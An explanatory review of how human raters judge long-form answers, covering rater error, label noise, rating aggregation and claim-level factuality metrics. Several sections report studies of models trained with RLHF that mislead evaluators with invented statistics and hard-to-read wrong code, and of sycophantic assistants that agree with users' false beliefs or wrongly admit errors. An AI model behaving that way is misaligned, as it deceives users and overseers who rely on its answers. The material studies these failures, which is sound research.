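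Krishna and colleagues interviewed their raters, mostly computer science graduate students. The raters were often unfamiliar with the subjects of the questions and found it hard to judge whether the answers were correct. They could use Wikipedia, but thought experts would judge accuracy better.

Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions, choosing the better answer and writing a paragraph explaining why. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Some pairs contained two answers from Reddit users, while the rest matched a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one from GPT-3. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer 62% of the time on average,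 but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer.

The researchers then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 that WebGPT's raters had written. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times, while WebGPT's raters mentioned it 20 times. For example, one expert noticed that an answer wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking down clots. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and six of the raters'. WebGPT's raters more often based their choices on conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups.

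The difference in attention to facts may be smaller than these counts suggest. The experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality, and the two groups judged different questions. The counts also don't measure how many errors either group missed.

### Does preference training make errors harder to find?

If raters favor convincing errors, optimisation should produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses a reward model. The researchers gave a model a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it and two possible answers, and the model chose one answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then saw the passage, the question,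 both answers and the argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers measured the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, before and after reinforcement learning. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only questions the model got wrong both times.

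| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

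Evaluators approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training, although the outputs were hardly any more correct. In the first row, their judgments after the training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues checked whether this was because the evaluators had tried less hard. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

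Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. One started by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case the model invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

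Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the code explain much of this. The training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model wasn't given the passage. The trained model could therefore learn to sound right without learning to be right. It also learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

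Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the training for the first row. On programming, they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat that training with the full descriptions.

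Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting inputs is common in widely used training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read long documents. That description fits many raters, but the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists, but think the experiment shows little about whether, or how much, ordinary training leads models to act on it. But the evaluators did see the passages, and their misjudgments don't depend on how the model came to write its arguments. Even before reinforcement learning, they accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers to questions about those passages.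 These rates are high partly because the test was hard and the time limit short, and raters who have more time and can look things up should do better.

### Raters who prefer agreement

A rater can also prefer a false claim because it matches what the user believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked the assistants factual questions and challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start.

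To test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

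Any one feature changed an answer's probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. In a separate test with well-written answers, people and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a truthful correction to an answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

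Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to select answers with the reward model from Claude 2's training. When they gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, the selected answers were more truthful. The reward model could evidently detect some false answers that it otherwise scored highly.

Later work suggests that the preference data contain less bias than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They used an AI grader to judge how much an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set. For three datasets, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it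 was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters' preference for agreement was stronger where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, it was strongest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects who judges and what they are asked to do. Chatbot Arena users vote for whichever answer they like, while the people who built Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

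A small preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. When the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair differ in agreeableness, raters prefer the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, a lead of about 0.35 points on a reward model's scale. With a penalty strength β of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the optimal model would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about six. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when the data is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement and still teach a model to agree in general.

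Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven model families in which the models agreed with users' stated wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

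### Tired and distressed raters

A rater may judge differently at the end of a long shift or after a day of reading disturbing text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes raters 15 points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. By the formula used above, the shift would multiply the odds of the favored kind of answer by about 1.8.

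Reporting and research have documented strain among people who moderate content or label harmful text, along with repeated exposure to violent material, high daily volumes and little mental health support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge much less direct evidence about people who compare answers. They propose to test whether strain affects these comparisons by checking if raters' preferences drift within a session or as exposure to distressing material builds up, which would require records that AI companies rarely publish.

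Their hypothesis is also more about emotional support than facts. They predict that strained raters will favor answers that comfort and validate people in distress, with little change on neutral requests for information. Even if this prediction is right, the effect may matter little for an explanation of thunder. Tiredness could still lead raters to check fewer claims, but the proposal doesn't include a measure of that.

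### Ways to help raters

WebGPT and GopherCite relied on sources to make checking easier, but raters don't always use sources well. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the faulty texts. All of them got this instruction, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted many wrong answers. Sources can also mislead raters when quoted selectively. Some of the arguments in that study used real fragments of the passage this way, much as GopherCite quoted a slogan as evidence that Red Bull gives people wings.

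Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to check texts for specific errors before giving overall scores. This group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than those of a group that hadn't been asked to check. Asking raters to look for specific errors makes their overall scores reflect those errors better, but raters can only take account of the errors they find, and the list may draw their attention away from other problems.

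Giving raters more time should help, because nobody can check a paragraph properly in two minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, since they gave everyone the same limits. They did treat the judgments of three to five people without a time limit as the correct answers, which assumes that unhurried readers working together are usually right. More time per comparison would also add many hours of work. WebGPT's comparisons would have taken about 10,800 hours instead of 3,600 if each had taken 30 minutes, as long as some of Xu and colleagues' experts needed.

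The clearest measured gain in catching errors came when Hosking and colleagues checked texts carefully themselves. They found factual errors in 20.3% of the texts, while their crowdworkers found them in 4.3%. But the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in skill, time and motivation, so we can't credit the gain to expertise alone.

Experts also disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Xu and colleagues' experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The researchers don't regard this as failure, since experts can agree on the facts and still weigh completeness against clarity differently. Experts can provide more information if they are asked to mark specific errors, which good style elsewhere in the answer then can't outweigh. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) had people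 with degrees in seven fields mark the faulty phrases or sentences in answers to 698 questions and explain what was wrong.

Another option is to have a language model write a critique that points out possible errors to the rater. Wen and colleagues mention this along with other forms of AI help, such as debate and automatically written tests. They say most of this work has never been tested on subtle, misleading errors, with Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques as an exception. They also tried to detect such errors automatically from a model's internal activity. The method was nearly perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

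Accurate critiques could help a lot. Suppose the invented rater who catches 30% of false claims gets a critique that points out 60% of them, and always accepts a correct criticism. The rater then catches 72% of the false claims and misses all four false claims less than 1% of the time. But suppose the critique also wrongly objects to 5% of true claims. A completely accurate answer with 26 claims would then face at least one false objection about 74% of the time, and a rater who trusted the critique would mark the answer down. Hosking and colleagues cite evidence of this risk from Si and colleagues (2023), who found that people can rely too much on a model's explanations when they are convincing but wrong.

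## How do the cleaning and combining of ratings change what the model learns?

Before training on ratings, researchers decide whose ratings to use, how much of each rating to keep, and what to do when raters disagree. These steps can remove mistakes, but they can also discard the judgment of the one rater who spotted a false claim.

### From a rater's notes to a training label

WebGPT raters first read an answer and its references and rated how trustworthy the references were. They then marked how well the references supported each claim in the answer and how relevant each claim was. After doing the same for the other answer, they compared the two on several qualities, such as coherence, and finally on overall usefulness. Each comparison had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Nakano and colleagues told raters to give unsupported information the most weight in the final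 verdict, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question.

Very little of this reached the reward model. For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole procedure only 10% of the time, and the rest of the time they had to give just a final verdict. The researchers then left out the notes and merged "much better" with "better", so only a win, a loss or a tie remained. Suppose one rater finds A much better because B invents a statistic, and another finds A better because B rambles. Both comparisons get the same label, so the reward model needs many such labels to learn that inventing statistics is worse than rambling. Training the reward model to predict the notes brought little benefit, perhaps partly because many were missing.

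Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite's reward model more information by training it to predict whether raters had marked an answer as plausible and as supported, as well as which answer they preferred. Because raters mark each answer separately, the marks can show that both answers to a question are bad, which a comparison can't.

The two teams also screened their raters. Nakano and colleagues put applicants through a paid trial of a few hours, checked their work by hand, and had every rater judge about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Menick and colleagues took all their training data from a pool of "super raters", who were admitted only if they chose the same answer as the researchers on 85% of a test set.

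A screen like this removes careless raters, but it also passes on the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers were wrong on one test pair in five, a flawless rater would agree with them 80% of the time and fail, while a rater who shared all their mistakes would score 100%.

Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, or a tenth each on average. If one of them had a habit such as marking down any answer with a long quotation, it would have affected about one label in ten. Such habits average out better when more people share the work. By a standard calculation (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the data had the variety of at most 18 equally busy raters.

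### What 73% agreement shows

WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. As calculated earlier, we would expect 73% agreement between two independent raters who each choose the more popular answer 84% of the time. The more popular answer may be the worse one, so raters may be right less often than that.

| Which answer is more popular | Each rater is right | Two raters agree |
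|---|---|---|
| Always the better one | 84% | 73% |
| The worse one on a quarter of pairs | 67% | 73% |
| Always the worse one | 16% | 73% |

The raters' agreement with the researchers doesn't show which row applies, because the instructions were to judge whether a claim was supported, not whether it was true. If a page that looks reliable repeats the proverb about lightning, a researcher and a rater following the same instructions will probably both accept it.

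The 84% figure also depends on ties, since a tie against a definite verdict counted as half an agreement. If each rater independently called 10% of pairs equal, and two ties counted as full agreement, the same 73% agreement rate would imply that raters chose the popular answer in 87% of their definite verdicts.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine ratings is majority vote, in which several raters judge the same pair and the most common choice becomes the label. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, and with 101 such raters the majority is almost never wrong.

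If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five raters is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Raters can be right less than half the time when wrong answers are more convincing than right ones, as they sometimes were to Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

Raters are probably good at some comparisons and bad at others. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of pairs, and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the false answer sounds more confident. Their average accuracy is 70%, and a majority vote of five raters is right 79% of the time. With more raters, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because extra votes cancel out random errors but not systematic ones.

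Voting also uses up ratings that could have covered more questions. If either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, a verdict that is right 84% of the time gives about 0.37 bits of information about which one is. Five such verdicts on different pairs give 1.8 bits, but a majority vote of five on one pair gives only 0.8. If errors are random, collecting one verdict on each of many pairs is therefore usually better, and the reward model averages out the errors as it learns from similar pairs. Some repeated ratings are still needed to measure how accurate the raters are.

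Majority vote is especially bad at finding factual errors, because most raters miss most of them. Results from Hosking and colleagues implied that a single crowdworker caught about 30% of the texts that contained factual errors. The table assumes five independent raters who each catch 30% of faulty answers and wrongly flag 5% of accurate ones.

| Flags needed to mark an answer as faulty | Faulty answers caught | Accurate answers wrongly marked |
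|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | 23% |
| Two of five | 47% | 2% |
| Three of five (majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would catch only about half as many faulty answers as a single rater. Requiring two flags catches about three times as many as a majority vote and still wrongly marks few accurate answers.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Majority vote counts every rater equally. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates together with the true labels. It starts from provisional labels, usually the majority vote, and measures how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to more accurate raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

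For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same large set of pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, but nobody knows this. If their errors are independent, Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while Ben and Carla agree on only 52%. The majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone.

Measured against the majority vote, Ana appears to be 82% accurate and the others 76% each. After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 60% and 60%, the only accuracies above chance that fit the three agreement rates. When Ben and Carla both disagree with Ana, the method gives her answer an 80% chance of being right, whereas the majority vote would reject it. That probability can be used directly as the training label, just as WebGPT used one half for ties.

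The full method estimates separate error rates for each kind of true label. This suits factual errors, where a flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If a fifth of all answers are faulty, the rates in the table above give a 78% probability that an answer flagged by two of five raters is faulty, although a majority vote would label it accurate.

The method relies on the raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carla both tend to prefer longer answers. Each is still right 60% of the time, but this shared habit now makes them agree on 82% of pairs. With nothing else changed, the method now estimates that Ben and Carla are 90% accurate and Ana 60%. Its labels are right 67% of the time, no better than the majority vote. Comparing raters only with each other can't reveal a mistake that most of them share, so somebody has to check at least some pairs against outside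 evidence.

### Random flips and systematic errors

Suppose that 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but each label has a 20% chance of being reversed by accident. A label in favor of A can then arise in two ways, from a rater who preferred A and whose label survived, or from one who preferred B and whose label flipped. If P is the true preference and η is the flip rate, the observed preference is

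P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η = P + (1 − 2P)η

which here is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that a model trained with DPO learns this diluted preference. The order of the two answers survives as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. With the penalty strength β at 0.2, as in the earlier examples, the optimal model would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 43 instead of 1,024.

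Randomly flipped labels shrink large reward gaps between answers the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, the observed preference for an answer can be at most 80%, which limits the gap to 1.39 points. If 99% of careful raters would reject an answer because of a dangerous falsehood, the true gap is 4.6 points but the observed one is only 1.35. A reward model trained on these labels penalizes a dangerous falsehood only slightly more than a moderate fault.

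Systematic errors can reverse the ranking of two answers. If the average flip rate is still 20%, but all the flips fall in the quarter of pairs where the false answer sounds more confident, then 80% of the labels on those pairs are flipped. The true 80% preference for the accurate answer appears there as 32%. The reward model then learns to score the false answer 0.75 points higher, and more data would only make this result more certain.

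### Robust DPO

If researchers know how often labels flip at random, they can correct for it. Robust DPO, or rDPO, replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(W, L) − ε ℓ(L, W)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the assumed flip rate, ℓ(W, L) is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled, and ℓ(L, W) is the loss if the label were reversed. At an assumed rate of 20%, the correction counts the ordinary loss 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the reversed loss. Any one pair may get the wrong correction, but over many pairs the contributions of the flipped labels cancel, and the average equals the loss on clean labels.

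The cancellation works only if ε is correct. In the example above, where random flips turn a true preference of 80% into an observed 68%, the model would learn the following preferences.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 68% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 20% (correct) | 80% |
| 30% | 95% |
| 35% | No limit: the score gap keeps growing |

In real data, nobody knows the exact rate of wrong labels, and it differs from pair to pair. In the example of systematic errors, correcting for the true average rate of 20% would make the estimates worse. It would lower the observed preference for the accurate answer from 32% to 20% on the quarter of pairs with confident false answers, and raise it from 80% to 100% on the remaining pairs, where no labels are wrong.

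### Experiments with flipped labels

Random labeling errors may harm reward models more than reported results suggest. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons. Shares of the peak make the results look better, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. If a model's peak accuracy were 65%, keeping 79% of it would leave 51%, hardly better than chance.

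Accuracy also counts only which answer scores higher, while optimisation uses the size of the gap between scores. A reward model can therefore keep most of its accuracy and still give the answering model a much weaker signal. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted preferences moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels, as the formula for random flips implies. They measured agreement with preferences and did not test factuality.

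Liang and colleagues measured the effect on the answering model. They flipped labels in sets of preferences about summaries and general instructions, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with fixed alternatives. The alternatives were the dataset's preferred summaries for the first set and an older OpenAI model's answers for the second. The table gives the win rates for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Summaries, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | Instructions, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
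|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 |
| Robust DPO | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 | 57.8 / 57.0 / 55.9 |
| ROPO | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 | 68.9 / 69.4 / 66.7 |

Robust DPO was slightly worse than ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels and better when they flipped 40%. It was also worse on summaries with another model, Mistral 7B, and 20% of labels flipped, where it won 54.4% of comparisons and DPO won 56.8%. Liang and colleagues attribute its limited success partly to its need for the exact error rate. The original labels also contained errors. If 20% of them were already wrong, flipping 20% of all the labels at random would make 32% wrong.

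Their own method, ROPO, changes how strongly each pair influences training. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model's current ranking, which helps when the label is right but does harm when it is wrong. ROPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the model is undecided. If the model is 95% sure that a pair's label is wrong, the pair's weight is 0.95 in DPO but 0.40 in ROPO. ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with pairs in which the rejected answer is a new one from the model.

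The win rates reflect GPT-4's preferences, so they don't show whether the answers became more accurate. In one test, the researchers discarded the fifth of pairs with the highest loss. They had flipped the labels of 60% of the discarded pairs and left the other 40% unchanged. When they ranked pairs by the DPO loss instead, 34% of the discarded pairs had flipped labels. Discarding pairs with unchanged labels could make answers less factual. If most raters miss a popular misconception, the few labels from raters who caught it will contradict the model and look like mistakes, so a filter based on loss would tend to remove them.

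### How noisy are public preference datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets using Cleanlab, which flags labels that look implausible given a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Judged by | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
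| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | People | 47.8% |

These figures are better read as measures of how unpredictable the labels are. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random mistakes, even a preference that everyone shared would match only about 52% of the labels, and the dataset would be almost useless. Many of the flagged labels more likely record close calls or differences in taste. HH-RLHF has many close calls, since Shen and colleagues found that the two answers in its pairs were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback.

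A low number of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are good either. A language model that always prefers the more confident answer would produce very predictable labels, and Cleanlab would flag few of them. The dataset with the fewest flagged labels may also contain many pairs that are hard to choose between. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined preferences from what is probably the same PKU collection and estimated that people would split almost evenly on most pairs.

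Pan and colleagues also built a filter that looks for labels that differ from those of similar texts and drops a chosen share of them from training. After they flipped some of the training labels, the filter reduced the reward model's mean squared error on three datasets, for example from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer. These tests covered helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail where errors follow a consistent pattern, as they would if raters shared a misconception.

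Correcting doubtful labels loses less information than deleting them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. Pairs near the bottom were the most likely to be mislabelled, so people relabelled them, and the researchers retrained the reward model and repeated the process. The researchers flipped the labels at the very bottom without human review.

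They report matching a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human work, on HH-RLHF and summary preferences. Matching means agreeing with existing human preferences, including any mistakes the raters shared. If the labelling model and the reward model both score a convincing falsehood above the other answer, that pair ends up near the top of the ranking, where people check less than 0.1% of the data.

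### When disagreement is information

Raters can disagree because somebody made a mistake or because they value different things. Majority vote treats the minority as mistaken in both cases. Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed explanation of thunder to a short one, and both are accurate. A single random rater chooses the detailed one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 points. A majority of five chooses it 68% of the time, a gap of 0.77. With β at 0.2, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the detailed explanation by about 46 instead of 8. This stronger preference would be an improvement if the minority had missed a fact, but they only wanted a shorter answer, and training makes such answers rarer. Keeping every verdict, or using 0.6 as the label, preserves the split. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss in their method partly because their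 addition pushes the model towards all-or-nothing preferences.

Raters are also hard to assess when comparisons have no single correct verdict. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. Suppose 60% of people would prefer response A, and an expert is also 60% likely to choose it. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flips a coin. If both figures are 90%, the careful rater agrees 82% of the time. For three of the four datasets studied, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level.

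They suggest giving raters some of the same pairs twice. If η is the share of comparisons that a rater judges carefully, and a careful rater gives a different verdict the second time with probability δ/2, the two verdicts match with probability

(1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

With δ at 0.1, this is 95% for a rater who is always careful and 86% for one who is careful 80% of the time. Differences of opinion between raters don't affect the result. But the check only detects randomness, so a rater who always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict both times and get a perfect score.

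Removing inconsistent raters can shift the labels in one direction. In *Position*, which questions whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Because the result concerns harm, it doesn't show whether consistent raters are better at noticing false claims.

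They also looked at why people contradict themselves, using 44 cases from another dataset in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the cases as ratings from people with no real opinion, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as faults in the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They would exclude or downweight ratings that don't reflect an opinion, and fix the task where it caused the problem.

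Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently, which consistency checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can be consistent, but the average of their ratings measures neither quality. Raters comparing long answers will disagree in the same way if one thinks "better" means "more accurate" and another thinks it means "easier to follow". Clearer instructions would help more than a better way of combining the ratings.

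When raters disagree about whether lightning can strike the same place twice, some of them are wrong, but when they disagree about length or tone, they may just have different tastes. An overall verdict on two answers mixes both kinds of question, and no single rule for combining ratings suits both. With WebGPT's claim-by-claim notes, the researchers could have treated them separately, by having someone check any claim that even one rater marked as unsupported and leaving disagreements about length as they were.

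## How is the factuality of a long answer measured?

Researchers now measure the factuality of a long answer by checking each claim, as WebGPT's raters did, but language models do most of the checking. Researchers adopted this method after an older way of scoring long answers failed.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Early work on ELI5 scored an answer by the words it shared with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score out of 100. Suppose the reference is "Lightning often strikes the same place twice". The false sentence "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 86, while "Tall buildings take repeated hits" is true and scores 0.

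Krishna and colleagues used ROUGE-L to score deliberately useless answers to the validation questions. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, and giving the reply to a random training question scored 16.2. Two published systems that retrieved documents scored 16.1 and 18.5. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet people preferred that human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer only 14%.

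### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks each claim against evidence, so it needs no reference answer. Two 2024 methods, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore, follow the same general procedure with some changes.

A language model first splits the answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, but FActScore's splitting doesn't ensure this. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and nobody can check that claim without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE adds a step that rewrites such claims to make sense alone. VeriScore avoids the extra step by giving the model the neighboring sentences while it extracts the claims.

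Splitting an answer too finely causes a different problem, because it can count one statement several times. In an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best such museums in the world. The last claim contains the other three.

The next step removes content that isn't worth checking or can't be checked, such as opinions, advice and analogies. How a metric treats this content can change a score a lot. Min and colleagues' annotators marked about 16% of the claims in biographies by Perplexity, an answer engine that searches the web, as irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. FActScore counts such claims as failures, which gave Perplexity a score of 71.5%. Leaving them out would raise it to about 85%.

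A program then looks for evidence. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default. VeriScore searches Google once, using the claim as the query, and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract.

Finally, a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Song and colleagues had three people do this by hand for 320 claims from models' answers. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so the search didn't settle most claims with that label. Missing evidence is a stronger sign that a claim is false when the source ought to mention the fact. One Perplexity biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but the Wikipedia pages for the actress and the film don't mention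 each other, which is fairly good evidence that the claim is false.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let C be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the share that it supports:

P = S / C

FActScore is the average of P over the answers a model gives, leaving out the questions it declines. A model can therefore score well by writing a few safe claims and declining hard questions. Measuring what an answer leaves out would require a list of everything it should contain, and for most questions no such list exists. SAFE and VeriScore instead compare the number of supported claims with a target number, K:

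recall at K = R = min(S / K, 1)

They combine the two in F1 at K, which is high only if both are high:

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R)

The table compares two invented answers, with K set at 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shorter | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The shorter answer has better precision, but the longer one has a better F1 despite its six unsupported claims. Until an answer reaches K supported claims, F1 simplifies to 2S / (C + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. For the shorter answer, that means any claim with a better than 31% chance of being supported. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher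 than the answer's current precision.

The score therefore depends heavily on K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, with K at 64, but only 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but its F1 at 64 was only 73.5, which implies roughly 40 supported claims per answer.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 21 for ELI5. Luo and colleagues use the median number of supported claims instead. With both methods, a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a short, direct answer loses points if other models pad theirs with extra information, and that it is debatable whether longer answers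 should always score higher.

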